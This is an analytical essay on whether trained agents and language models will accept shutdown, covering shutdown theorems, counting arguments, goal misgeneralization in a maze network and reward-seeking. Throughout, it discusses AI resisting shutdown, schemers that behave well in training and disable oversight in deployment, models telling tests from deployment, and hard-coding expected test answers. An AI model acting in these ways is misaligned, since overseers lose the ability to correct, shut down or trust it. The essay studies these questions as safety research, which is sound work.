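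A certificate that a policy will reach its target can assign a nonnegative number to every state, such that the number falls by at least a fixed amount per step on average until the policy gets there. The size of the environment and the desired confidence are provably not enough to calculate how many samples are needed to find a valid certificate, because the only route to the target may be a transition so rare that it never appears in the samples. If the observer knows a lower limit for all nonzero transition probabilities, a sufficiently accurate model of the environment yields a valid certificate. In experiments, certificates often remained valid even when the model was less accurate than the proof requires.

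*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) considers a weaker requirement, that a machine stay within its safety limits up to a fixed time. The policy is trained on a simplified model of the machine, and a lower-level controller carries out the policy's commands on the real machine. The better the controller follows those commands, the higher the guaranteed probability of staying safe. Designers can also leave a margin by setting stricter limits in training. The approach works because designers can describe how the simplified model differs from the real machine. Such differences are harder to describe for an agent that will act among people.

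### Fixed policies and language models

The second theorem by Gunter and colleagues doesn't require a reward function. It concerns how much a given policy's probability of eventually shutting down can fall when the environment changes. In their main application, the policy is a language model. Each state contains the model's internal representation of its input, which is a list of numbers taken from one of its layers, along with facts about the world that the model can't observe. Each action is a token, the unit of text that the model produces.

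The size of a change has two parts. The first is the total change in the environment's transition probabilities. The second is the total distance the representations move, multiplied by half the number of states and by b, a bound on how quickly the model's output probabilities can change as a representation moves.

For small enough changes, the probability of shutdown falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

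B = 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of shutdown states).

Here λ measures how slowly the agent leaves the states from which it can still reach shutdown. If the agent shuts down with probability 10% at every step, λ is 0.9 and B is 110 for a single shutdown state. A change of size 0.0001 can lower the probability of shutdown by at most 1.1 percentage points. If the agent shuts down with probability 1% at every step, B is 10,100 and the same change gives a limit of 101 percentage points, which is uninformative because a probability can't fall by more than 100 points.

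Large state spaces make this worse. With 1,000 states, b equal to 1, and each representation moving by only 0.0001, the size of the change is already 50. A language model can receive far more than 1,000 different inputs, so the theorem is a long way from being usable to certify one in practice.

The guarantee is also one-sided, because a tiny change can't suddenly make shutdown much less likely but can make it much more likely. For example, an agent that loops forever never shuts down, but with a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown on each lap, it eventually shuts down with probability 1. "Playing dead" does not contradict the guarantee, because sending the agent to standby wherever it would have shut down is a large change in transition probabilities, even though it is small in the bisimulation metric.

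Since the theorem concerns only what the policy does, it also applies to a model that has learned the wrong goal, and testers would not need to know what that goal is. They could run the model many times in a sealed test environment, record how often it shuts down, and then use how far the representations move to bound how much that rate could fall in deployment.

But that distance is likely to grow as models improve. Gunter and colleagues point out that a more capable model will be better at telling tests from deployment, so its representations of the two will be further apart and the guarantee will be weaker. Developers can at least measure the distance directly to see whether it is growing.

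## Whether training picks a compatible goal at random

The shutdown theorem compares numbers of goals. Turning those numbers into probabilities requires an assumption about how training picks among the goals. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. They call this a simplifying assumption and ask for work on how likely it is to hold.

The proof also works under a weaker assumption. It only swaps the reward of the shutdown state, s_term, with that of a recurrent state, so it is enough that each goal favouring shutdown is no more likely than any of the n goals these swaps turn it into. For example, small rewards could be much more common than large ones, as long as they are equally common in s_term and in the states where the agent could stay.

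Training doesn't have to pick at random for two compatible goals to end up equally likely. Suppose each goal has some probability before training, and training only removes the goals that don't fit the data. The remaining goals keep their relative probabilities, so two that were equally likely before training are equally likely afterwards. Which of the remaining goals are more likely then depends on the learning process's inductive bias, meaning which goals it favours before it receives any data.

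### How much bias it takes

We saw earlier that if each goal that favours shutdown is w times as likely as each of the n goals its swaps produce, the minimum odds of the agent carrying on fall from n : 1 to n : w. The probability of shutdown is then at most w/(w + n).

| Bias w | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| 3 | 50% | 23% | 3% |
| 10 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
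| 100 | 97% | 91% | 50% |

When w equals n, the limit is one half, and beyond that the theorem no longer predicts that the agent will probably carry on.

Only lopsided goals reach these limits. In the earlier example with three places to stay, uniform rewards and a shutdown state that gives its reward only once, one goal in 4,000 favours shutdown. For training to pick such a goal half the time, each one would have to be 3,999 times as likely as each of the others. If the shutdown state keeps giving its reward, one goal in four favours shutdown, and each would only have to be three times as likely.

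Large biases are easy to produce. One standard way of preferring simple goals halves a goal's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. If the goals that favour shutdown need ten fewer bits than their swapped versions, w is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the limit is 91% even when n is 100. If they need ten more bits, w is 1/1,024, and the limit is about 0.03% even when n is only 3.

### One room described ten ways

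The number n depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay in a room permanently, so n is 1 and the guarantee is one half. Now suppose the description also records the position of a dial that does nothing, which the agent can set to any of ten positions as it enters. The agent can now stay in any of ten states, so n is 10 and the guarantee rises to ten elevenths, although the room is the same.

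We could just as well record the dial's position when the agent is off, but the theorem would then no longer apply, because it allows only one shutdown state. The table gives the share of goals that favour shutdown when rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9.

| Divided by dial position | Shutdown pays once | Shutdown keeps paying |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 50% |
| The room only | 1 in 110 billion | 9% |
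| The off state only | 9% | 91% |
| Both | 1 in 20 billion | 50% |

If shutdown keeps giving reward at every later step, the choice of what to record can reverse the prediction. If it gives reward only once, most goals favour carrying on in every row, but the size of the majority is almost arbitrary.

The problem comes from giving each dial position its own reward. A goal that ignores the dial gives all ten versions of the room the same reward. Swapping the reward of s_term with that of one version produces a goal that depends on the dial. If we allow only goals that ignore the dial, these swaps produce goals outside the permitted set, and the theorem guarantees nothing until we merge the ten versions back into one state.

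A principled rule for merging states is hard to find. Bisimulation, discussed earlier, merges states with the same rewards and the same futures, but to use it we would need to know the goal we are trying to predict. If we leave out the rewards and merge all states with the same futures, we merge too much. The three places to stay in the earlier example would become one, because the agent stays put in each.

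Krakovna and Kramar's informal definition of a goal, as a set of internal representations, is a better starting point. On that definition, a goal can depend only on differences that the network represents. If the network doesn't represent the dial, the ten versions of the room count as one. We would then have to study the network to find n, and might still overestimate it, because a network can represent a dial that doesn't affect its goal. n could turn out to be much smaller. In Turner and Tadepalli's game example, describing goals by types of item instead of by whole screens reduced a huge majority to 3 to 1.

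### The dispute over counting arguments

The rule behind the uniform draw is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) applies a classic objection, Bertrand's paradox, to claims about the goals of AI systems. Suppose someone draws a chord of a circle at random. How likely is it to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? Picking two random endpoints on the circumference gives 1/3. Picking a random point on a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2. Picking a random midpoint inside the circle gives 1/4. The question has no answer until we know how the person draws the chord.

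Part of this objection does not affect the shutdown theorem. Whether we draw each reward uniformly or draw its square uniformly, all permutations of a goal are equally likely, because both methods treat every state alike. But the paradox does apply to the choice of states, as the dial shows.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a related argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. They quote a version from a report by Joe Carlsmith, according to which a very wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme and so earn high reward, whereas a non-scheming system needs fairly specific goals to earn it. On this argument, training should therefore produce a schemer, other things equal.

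Belrose and Pope answer the counting argument with a parody about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, the number of ways to answer the remaining problems is 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008, and nearly all of them are wrong on almost every problem. The argument therefore implies that the trained network should fail on new problems, but real networks generalize to them. It also implies that larger networks generalize worse, because they can express more functions, but wider networks usually generalize better.

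Some networks fit the training data but fail on other data. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained classifiers to do badly on test data. These classifiers had nearly perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on the test data, where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training passed close to such classifiers but ended at a different one that scored 98.5%.

The parody fits Krakovna and Kramar's premise even better than it fits Carlsmith's argument. In their model, an unvisited state can have any reward, whatever the network learned in training, just as an unseen sum can have any answer. A network that learns to value coins in training levels and still values them in new levels violates this assumption. The objection weakens their conclusion less than their premise, because they predict only one choice, and a very uneven distribution over goals could still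 lead to it.

In the comments on the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger defends a corrected count that gives simple rules more weight because they leave more of a network free to vary. For example, a 10-bit program leaves 20 bits free in a 30-bit string, so 2²⁰ strings contain it, while only 2¹⁰ contain a given 20-bit program. The rule for addition is much shorter than a table of arbitrary answers, so this count predicts that networks will generalize.

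Counting in this way makes the result depend on which goals are simple, and one commenter asks what the counting still adds. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Another commenter answers that we can multiply the number of goals of each kind by their relative probability. That is correct, but we need to know w to do this for the shutdown theorem.

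Carlsmith prefers what he calls a hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we can explain why training avoids it. Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would have wrongly predicted overfitting. Defenders reply that this failure is evidence about goals only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against the goals in question. The reply is fair, but the hazy argument only gives us reason not to be confident that an agent will accept shutdown. It doesn't support a specific figure such as n/(n + 1).

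There is a similar exchange in the comments on the 2026 post. A critic argues that friendly goals would be a tiny part of almost any space of goals unless someone put very specific information into the description. The post's author replies that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. Even if the critic is right about friendliness, the claim does not carry over to shutdown, which is a single choice. In the dial example, the share of goals that favor shutting down ranges from 9% to 91% across reasonable descriptions.

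Some philosophers use a random draw to represent ignorance. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as any permutation of it, and that no region of possible goals has probability zero. These assumptions are close to the weaker premise the shutdown proof needs, but Tarsney uses them to describe what an observer doesn't know about an agent. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that the claim may predict little without information about the particular agent's goals. According to Tarsney, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also reasons about randomly selected desires, agrees that some goals are useful for achieving most others but does not count power-seeking among them.

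Krakovna and Kramar make a claim about trained agents, so an observer's ignorance isn't enough to support it. An engineer who doesn't know which goals a training method favors has a reason to assign equal probabilities to permuted goals, but the method may still strongly favor some of them.

### What gradient descent selects

Several groups have tested whether trained networks, mostly image or text classifiers, resemble networks picked at random from those that fit the training data. Engineers train such a network by gradient descent, starting with random weights (the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs) and adjusting them step by step to reduce its errors. The random alternative, called guess and check, is to keep drawing complete sets of weights until one fits the training data.

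*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported that two variants of gradient descent found particular functions about as often as randomly drawing weights that fit the training data would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network a million times on the same 10,000 handwritten digits to label each as odd or even, starting from new random weights each time. They stopped each run once the network made no mistakes on the training digits, then recorded its answers on 100 other digits, for which there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers. To estimate what random draws would produce, they used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

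The two methods had 913 sets of answers in common, which made up 97.7% of the training results and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of these sets accounted for 90% of the probability under either method. For the most common sets, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% after training and 1.61% for the random draws. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other architectures, datasets and training algorithms, and smaller differences that depended on the training settings.

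In these experiments, training acted much like a random draw from the weights that fit the data, but nothing like a uniform draw from the functions that fit. Random weights produced some fitting functions hundreds of orders of magnitude more often than others, with a strong bias towards simple functions with few errors. Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw is over reward vectors, which are more like functions than weights, so these results count against it.

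Suppose random draws of weights were equally likely to produce each of the permuted goals, but gradient descent was consistently ten times more likely to choose the ones that favour shutdown. Then w would be 10, enough to overturn the guarantee whenever n is less than 10. Differences in both directions would weaken the guarantee less, because they would partly cancel out.

Later studies disagree about how well guess and check works. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chiang and colleagues found it about as good as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein pointed to confounding factors in those experiments and found guess and check worse in their own, especially in wide networks.

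Alexander and colleagues avoid such confounding factors by proving theorems about a simplified network that multiplies several matrices together to reconstruct a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements. As the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. As it gets deeper, guess and check becomes perfect. In their experiments, gradient descent generalized well throughout. The theorem on width covers networks with an antisymmetric activation function, meaning f(−x) = −f(x). The theorem on depth covers only networks with no activation function.

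Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study ReLU networks, whose units leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. This function isn't antisymmetric, so the theorem on width does not apply. Suppose that a small network, 5 units wide and 2 layers deep, can compute the correct answers. Madhow and Wang prove a bound for a larger network, 100 units wide and 10 layers deep, whose weights are drawn uniformly from those that fit the training data. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its error rate is at most about 5 × 2 × 100 × 10 = 10,000 divided by the number of training examples. With a million examples, the bound is about 1%. The small network can be built into the larger one in many ways, so weights that compute nearly the right function take up far more of the space of possible weights than weights that fit the data but generalize badly. A weaker guarantee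 holds even if some training labels are wrong.

These studies measure errors on new examples of the same kind as the training data, so they don't show what an agent would do when it meets an off switch that never appeared in training. Madhow and Wang's guarantee weights each error by how often that input occurs in the distribution the training examples came from, so errors on inputs that never occur there don't count. Random draws and gradient descent could agree on every ordinary digit and still disagree in the states that matter for the shutdown theorem.

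### Do simpler goals accept shutdown?

These experiments did not measure goals, so for now we can only reason from examples, and some simple goals favour shutdown while others favour carrying on. The all-zero goal is about as simple as a goal can be, and it leaves the agent indifferent between the two. Losing 1 point per step, which the theorem excludes, is nearly as simple and favours shutdown. Gaining 1 point per coin favours carrying on as long as there are coins to collect. A goal of collecting coins but being off after someone asks is much closer to what designers would want, but it takes longer to state than a goal of only collecting coins.

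In the theorem's setting, a bias toward simple goals probably makes shutdown less likely. Suppose the learned goal multiplies each feature of a state by a number, with one number for coins and one for being off. Training makes the number for coins large but leaves the number for being off near its starting value of about zero, because the agent was never off in training. The agent carries on whenever it can reach enough coins. This goal is more likely than its swapped version, so w is below 1 and the case for expecting the agent to carry on is stronger than in the uniform draw. But the agent carries on because its goal gives coins a high value, and it would do so even if it had only one place to go.

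The agent might also treat being off as similar to the end of a level. A CoinRun level ends when the agent reaches the coin, so an agent could come to value the ending itself. If that learned reward carried over to being off, the bias would favour shutdown.

Belrose and Pope argue that the known biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, but a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on subtle cues that it is no longer being tested. Accepting or refusing shutdown need not involve such a change. The smooth continuation in a new level is for the agent to do what it always did in training, whether that was carrying on or shutting down when told to. Practice in training should then transfer to new levels even if each level has its own off state. If training picked a compatible goal at random, such practice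 would have no effect, as we saw earlier.

Belrose and Pope also warn that "simple" can become another word for "likely". If we measure simplicity by description length in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, we cannot use simplicity to find out which hypotheses are likely. For the shutdown question, we would need to know which goals are simple for the network being trained, and the length of an English description is a poor guide to that.

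### Selection by behaviour in training

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, in which cognitive patterns compete rather than being chosen at random. A cognitive pattern is a pattern in a system's computation that drives its actions. It is more likely to influence the deployed system if the actions it produces in training cause training to keep it.

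*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of the model's authors, describes three kinds of pattern that could do well in this competition. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment, or something close to it such as reward, for its own sake. Schemers want that influence as a means to a long-term goal, which could be almost anything. Kludges pursue a collection of proxies that happened to work in training, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program.

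The most successful patterns of each kind behave identically in training, but the follow-up predicts that they will act differently in deployment. A schemer might disable oversight, whereas a kludge is unlikely to carry out an unprecedented strategy competently. By extension, a schemer would avoid shutdown if staying on gave it more power, a system that seeks reward would shut down if that earned the most reward, and a kludge might repeat whatever it did in the most similar training situation. To predict whether the agent avoids shutdown, we would need the relative probabilities of these motivations, and the number of recurrent states would matter much less.

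The two models also differ when some goals score slightly worse than others in training. Krakovna and Kramar give every compatible goal the same probability and every other goal none. Under selection, small differences in score can accumulate. Suppose that each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by its score, and that one pattern scores 99% as well as another. After 500 rounds, it has about 1/150 of the other's influence. If developers penalized resistance to shutdown in training, even a small penalty could therefore create a large bias towards accepting shutdown. But selection could not favor a pattern that never resists over one that resists only in deployment, because neither would incur the penalty. We would again need an assumption about which of the two was more likely to arise in the first place.

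The follow-up post acknowledges a larger omission, which is that the selection model ignores how AI systems might change their own motivations by reflecting on them. The post says this could be the dominant influence. It also predicts that motivations will change during deployment, particularly if systems gain better memory, keep learning and communicate more effectively with other copies of themselves. Krakovna and Kramar's model does not allow for such changes, because the agent keeps the same reward vector after training.

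## Whether trained networks have goals in the required sense

The shutdown theorem applies only if the trained agent has a goal, regardless of how training selects it. Krakovna and Kramar put this first in their list of assumptions for others to examine. The title of their paper responds to a challenge from Rohin Shah, who argued in 2023 that no current notion of an AI system's "objective" is both probable and predictive. A notion is probable if there is a good argument that the systems we build will have an objective in that sense. It is predictive if knowing that a system has such an objective, and how it behaved in training, lets us foresee significant parts of its behaviour in new situations.

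### Six meanings of "objective"

Shah divides notions of a system's objective into structural ones, which identify the objective with some part of the system or its training, and behavioural ones, which infer it from what the system does.

| Notion | What counts as the objective | Probable | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural, outer | The reward function used in training | yes | no |
| Structural, inner, strict | The metric by which a large circuit in the network evaluates outcomes | no | yes |
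| Structural, inner, loose | Some goal that the network does something like optimizing for | yes | no |
| Behavioural, everywhere, unrestricted | Any function that the agent's behaviour maximizes in every situation | yes | no |
| Behavioural, everywhere, simple | A simple function of that kind | no | yes |
| Behavioural, training | Any function that the agent's behaviour in training maximizes | yes | no |

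Trained agents probably have goals in the outer sense, because every reinforcement learner has a training reward. But that reward is a poor guide to what agents do in new situations, where current ones typically stop acting competently and occasionally pursue some other goal well.

If a network contained a circuit that scored outcomes and searched for the best one, we could use its metric to predict the network's plans in any situation. Shah sees no strong reason to expect such a circuit. He imagines an agent with broad knowledge of the world that is fine-tuned to solve mazes without loops. The agent might plan a route to the exit, or it might follow the left-hand wall, which always works in such mazes. Both methods are simple, so we can't use a bias towards simplicity to predict which one the agent will learn. The loose notion of a goal covers both methods, so it predicts little about what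 the agent would do in a maze with loops.

The unrestricted "everywhere" notion is too easy to satisfy, because we can always write down a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Requiring a simple function, such as the number of paperclips, restores the predictions, but Shah knows of no strong argument that deep learning produces agents with such objectives.

The last row is the training-compatible goal. Shah writes that it is reasonable to say AlphaZero's objective is to win at Go, even though it doesn't play perfectly. But this describes AlphaZero only in the kind of position in which people have watched it play, and many functions fit those games but differ everywhere else.

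Shah still finds the arguments for AI risk plausible enough to justify work on alignment, but not to justify confidence in disaster. He would rather drop the word "objective" and state the prediction directly, with the reason for expecting it. A commenter objected that we predict people quite well by talking about their goals. Shah replied that with people we can rely on long experience and introspection, and that someone who says Alice is trying to advance her career isn't claiming that she cares about nothing else.

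### Predicting one choice without knowing the goal

Krakovna agrees that the training-compatible set doesn't predict how a network will generalize, but argues that one can still predict power-seeking because most goals in the set lead to it. She points out that the paper's title describes power-seeking, not the goals, as predictive.

The earlier example with three places to stay shows how this can work. If the shutdown state keeps giving reward and all rewards come from the same distribution, an agent with a random goal has a 25% chance of ending up in each of A, B, C and shutdown. We can't say where it will go, but if we predict that it won't shut down, we will be right 75% of the time. The same is true if we predict that it won't go to B, since shutdown is unlikely here only because it is one of four places. If the shutdown state gives its reward only once, a random goal is less likely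 to favor shutdown than any of the other three places, so the prediction is specifically about shutdown.

Either way, the answer meets Shah's second test, since whether an agent accepts shutdown is surely a significant part of its behaviour. But it makes the first test harder to pass. Shah rates training-compatible goals as probable because the definition covers only behaviour in training. The proof also requires the agent to do what is best by the same goal in s_new, a state it has never visited. That is an "everywhere" objective, at least for the states in the proof. If we allow any reward vector, including the all-zero one, every agent has such an objective, but we can't predict anything from that. The prediction comes from the random draw, so it has to be probable that training produces agents that act like optimizers of a randomly drawn goal, even in new situations.

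### What reward does in training

Krakovna also published the argument as a forum post in 2023. Turner, whose theorems the argument extends, criticized it in the comments. Much of his criticism rests on his 2022 thesis that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained by reinforcement learning.

The thesis concerns policy-gradient methods, which include PPO. In the simplest of them, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the algorithm changes the network's weights by an amount proportional to the reward, in the direction that makes the action more likely. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go left or right, and we choose the step size so that a reward of 1 for going left raises the probability of going left from 50% to about 73%. A reward of 2 would raise it to about 88%, and a reward of 0 would leave it at 50%. This procedure doesn't require the network to represent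 the reward or to want it.

Turner describes a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Pressing the button strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, and these are probably about rubbish. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it doesn't automatically have a reason to press it. Turner concludes that trained agents will not primarily value their reward signal, and that a reward function is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement than as a statement of how good each outcome is.

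Other researchers dispute the first claim. A contribution to *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that the claim fails even for policy-gradient methods because of meta-learning, where training produces a network that itself runs a learning algorithm. That inner algorithm could seek reward. Another critic says the thesis covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of learners, which doesn't include people or language models.

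Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He had argued that thoughts about reward would come too late in training to become an agent's main motive, but a language model learns about reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen such thoughts from the start. By a reward-seeker he means a system that reliably chooses reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward. Language models that write the expected test answers into a program don't meet this definition, because they are exploiting a flaw in the task rather than tampering with the reward. When Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Those trials tested only for tampering,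 and a model could pursue reward without changing its reward function.

Krakovna and Kramar's argument doesn't require agents to value the training reward. They themselves cite Turner's thesis as a reason why a trained agent may not optimize the reward it received. Turner objects that they replace that reward with another reward function. He sees no reason why a network should represent a number for each state and maximize the discounted sum of those numbers. He also thinks their use of "goal" to mean a reward function is harmful, because it encourages readers to confuse the training signal with the network's own goals.

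### The mouse and the cheese

As evidence, Turner used a maze-solving network from the work of Langosco and colleagues. It controls a mouse and receives reward only when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese, which also ends the run. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. The network's input is a 64 × 64 pixel image of the whole maze, and it has no memory of earlier steps.

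When Turner and his collaborators put the cheese away from the top right corner, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They looked at the square where the two routes diverge and found that the mouse's choice depended on the path length from there to the cheese. It also depended on the straight-line distance, even after they controlled for path length. The effect of straight-line distance is odd for an agent that wants to reach the cheese quickly, since the mouse can't walk through walls.

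The researchers could also change the mouse's choice by altering the network's activations. They recorded the activations in the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was moving. The mouse then ignored the cheese most of the time and headed for the top right. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a later project on the same network, found that many channels in its last convolutional layer act as directions such as "go up" or "go right". Following these directions leads to the cheese when the cheese is in its usual region, but often leads to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. The project suggests that the misgeneralization may be confined to particular channels.

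According to Turner, the random draw gives almost no probability to this behaviour. A goal compatible with training can reward anything outside it, such as standing in the bottom left square, and most compatible goals involve neither cheese nor the top right. Suppose that each of ten new mazes has 100 squares where the mouse could stay, and that it goes to the cheese in five mazes and to the corner in the other five. If the rewards are independent and the agent discounts future rewards only slightly, a random goal produces this record with a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰, even if we ignore that the cheese ends the run. Under a hypothesis that gives the cheese and the corner an even chance in every maze, the probability is about 1 in 1,000.

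Turner had predicted something like the second pattern before he saw any results, because he expected training to give the network motivations related to whatever regularly accompanied its reward. Krakovna replied that "motivations" was undefined, which makes it hard to tell whether such a hypothesis is wrong. That is a fair criticism of the theory behind the prediction, but the prediction itself was clear enough to test, as Turner pointed out, and the results did not contradict it.

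### Does the goal have to be inside the network?

A commenter called Daniel thought Turner was attacking a claim the argument doesn't need. A policy can be optimal for a reward function even if no part of the network represents that function, just as an object labelled with the wrong momentum still obeys conservation of momentum. The standard theorem that derives a utility function from consistent preferences doesn't require an agent to represent the function either.

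Turner had also cited Langosco and colleagues' finding that the CoinRun agent's actions didn't match the network's estimates of future reward. Daniel again replied that the agent's actions have to be consistent with some value function, which needn't be the one labelled as such in the network. This seems correct. The mismatch is evidence against a single goal guiding the whole network, but the actions on their own might still fit a reward for moving right.

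Krakovna accepted the point and reworded the forum post to assume "some form of implicit internal representation of desired state features or concepts", which she meant to be broad enough to include the circuits Turner had found in the maze network. The paper keeps the older wording about internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes.

Turner answered that one can nearly always find a reward function that fits behaviour after the fact. How far this is true depends on what we count as a state. If the rewards in each maze are independent of those in every other, no comparison between mazes can contradict the claim that the mouse maximizes some reward. Within a single maze, the claim is more restrictive. Suppose the mouse can settle in either of two squares, L and R, and each of two junctions is equally far from both squares. If the mouse goes to L from the first junction, L's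 reward must be at least as high as R's. If it goes to R from the second, L's reward can be no higher than R's. The two rewards must then be equal, which doesn't explain either choice.

Turner's team weakly suspected that the mouse is inconsistent in this way, with priorities that shift as it moves through the maze. They also described a reward function that might fit, in which the mouse gains more at each step the closer it is to the top right and gains a fixed amount for sharing a square with the cheese. This account also assumes that the mouse discounts later rewards and doesn't know that the cheese ends the run. They doubted that it would survive a detailed check, which they had not yet done. The maze experiment therefore leaves open whether some reward function describes the mouse, but it is strong evidence against assuming that such a function is drawn at random.

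Krakovna suggested that the model also covers an agent with several learned goals that pursues different ones in different situations. This works for a single decision controlled by one goal, because we can treat that goal as the random draw, and the majority is the same. It is less convincing if several goals influence the same decision, as the cheese and the corner seem to, because the resulting behaviour may not be optimal for any of them. Turner denied that the theorem covers such agents. He expects them to seek power, but he thinks the post contains no valid argument for this.

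### The end of a level as a test of the theorem

Krakovna's defence was that the model can predict power-seeking even though it can't predict generalization in detail. The maze game offers a way to check this, because eating the cheese ends the run and so has the same structure as shutdown. (The following comparison comes from applying the theorem to the game, not from the exchange.)

Suppose the mouse is next to the cheese in a new maze with 99 other squares, all of which it can reach and revisit. Moving to the cheese leads with certainty to a terminal state that the mouse has never visited, and no training state is reachable. If rewards are nonnegative and the discount factor is high, the theorem applies with n = 99. Ignoring ties, under at least 99% of the compatible goals in each orbit, the mouse steps away from the cheese and keeps running. This holds even if the cheese is in its usual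 region, because the states in a new maze are still new.

But a network that has learned the game also eats the cheese in ordinary new mazes. Under the random draw, agents trained by reinforcement learning would learn to finish their training levels but almost no others.

Cheese is exactly what training rewarded, whereas an off switch may resemble nothing in training, and the comparison doesn't show that the mouse would accept being switched off. However, the theorem doesn't depend on resemblance to training. To explain why the mouse eats the cheese, we have to assume that the mouse values cheese in new mazes as it did in old ones. This assumption rules out the goal produced by swapping the cheese's reward with that of an empty square in one new maze, and without that goal the theorem's guarantee no longer follows.

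By the end of the exchange, Turner had granted that power-seeking is predictable if the assumptions hold, and said that he had mixed up Shah's two words. He still thought the assumptions were improbable, which makes power-seeking less probable to the extent that the case for it rests on them. For other reasons, he put the overall probability of power-seeking reasonably high. Krakovna had already conceded that her premise about what agents learn is strong and may be false. They disagree largely about whether a precise model with such an assumption is worth having. Krakovna values it because precise claims can turn out to be wrong, while Turner wrote that "it's better to be informal and right than to be formal and wrong".

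Turner had once taken the opposite side in a similar argument with the researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo pointed out that a network starting from random weights might get stuck early and never form anything like a goal. When Ngo added that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, Turner defended them as a simplified case from which one could work towards real agents. Ngo remained sceptical, partly because the goals agents might learn are very different from the reward functions we can write down. Turner later called his failure to listen a serious error. In the comments on Krakovna's post, he said he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking theorems.

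### Language models and the KL penalty

In his first comment, Turner named language models as the systems he cared about. Krakovna answered that the post assumes a standard reinforcement-learning setup and isn't meant for language models, though some version of the result might hold for fine-tuned ones. Turner couldn't find a formal assumption that excluded fine-tuning until someone privately pointed out the KL penalty to him. He then agreed that this penalty puts language models outside the scope of the result.

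Developers commonly add this penalty when they fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning. It grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those it had before, so the model has to trade reward against staying close to its earlier behaviour. For a single choice, the best compromise is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a model accepted shutdown 99% of the time before fine-tuning, and refusing now earns 1 more than accepting. If β is 1, the best policy refuses in only about 2.7% of cases. If β is 0.1, it refuses in more than 99%.

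The penalty undermines the proof because the best policy no longer depends on rewards alone. Swapping rewards makes this model more likely to refuse than to accept only if the reward for refusing is then at least 4.6β higher than the reward for accepting. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 1, no swap can produce a difference that large.

This exclusion is limited, because rewards still dominate when the penalty's weight β is small, and some newer methods for training models to reason, such as DAPO (2025), omit the penalty. Other obstacles remain. For instance, a growing conversation never returns to the same state, so it has none of the recurrent states that the theorem counts.

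### Do language models have consistent preferences?

If only consistent behaviour matters, as Daniel argued, researchers can look for it without finding a goal inside the network. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for consistency in the stated preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, presenting the pairs in both orders. They then fitted a utility, with some random variation, to each state.

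The fit improved as models became more capable, and cycles, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer. In the largest models, less than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model decided each pair by tossing a coin. On more open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

These results are evidence that a language model's answers are not just noise, but they fall well short of what the shutdown theorem requires. A model that had learned from its training text which events people welcome would rank them consistently even if it never acted to bring them about. Following the ranking 60% of the time is also far from optimal behaviour, though the retargetability theorem allows for some randomness in an agent's choices.

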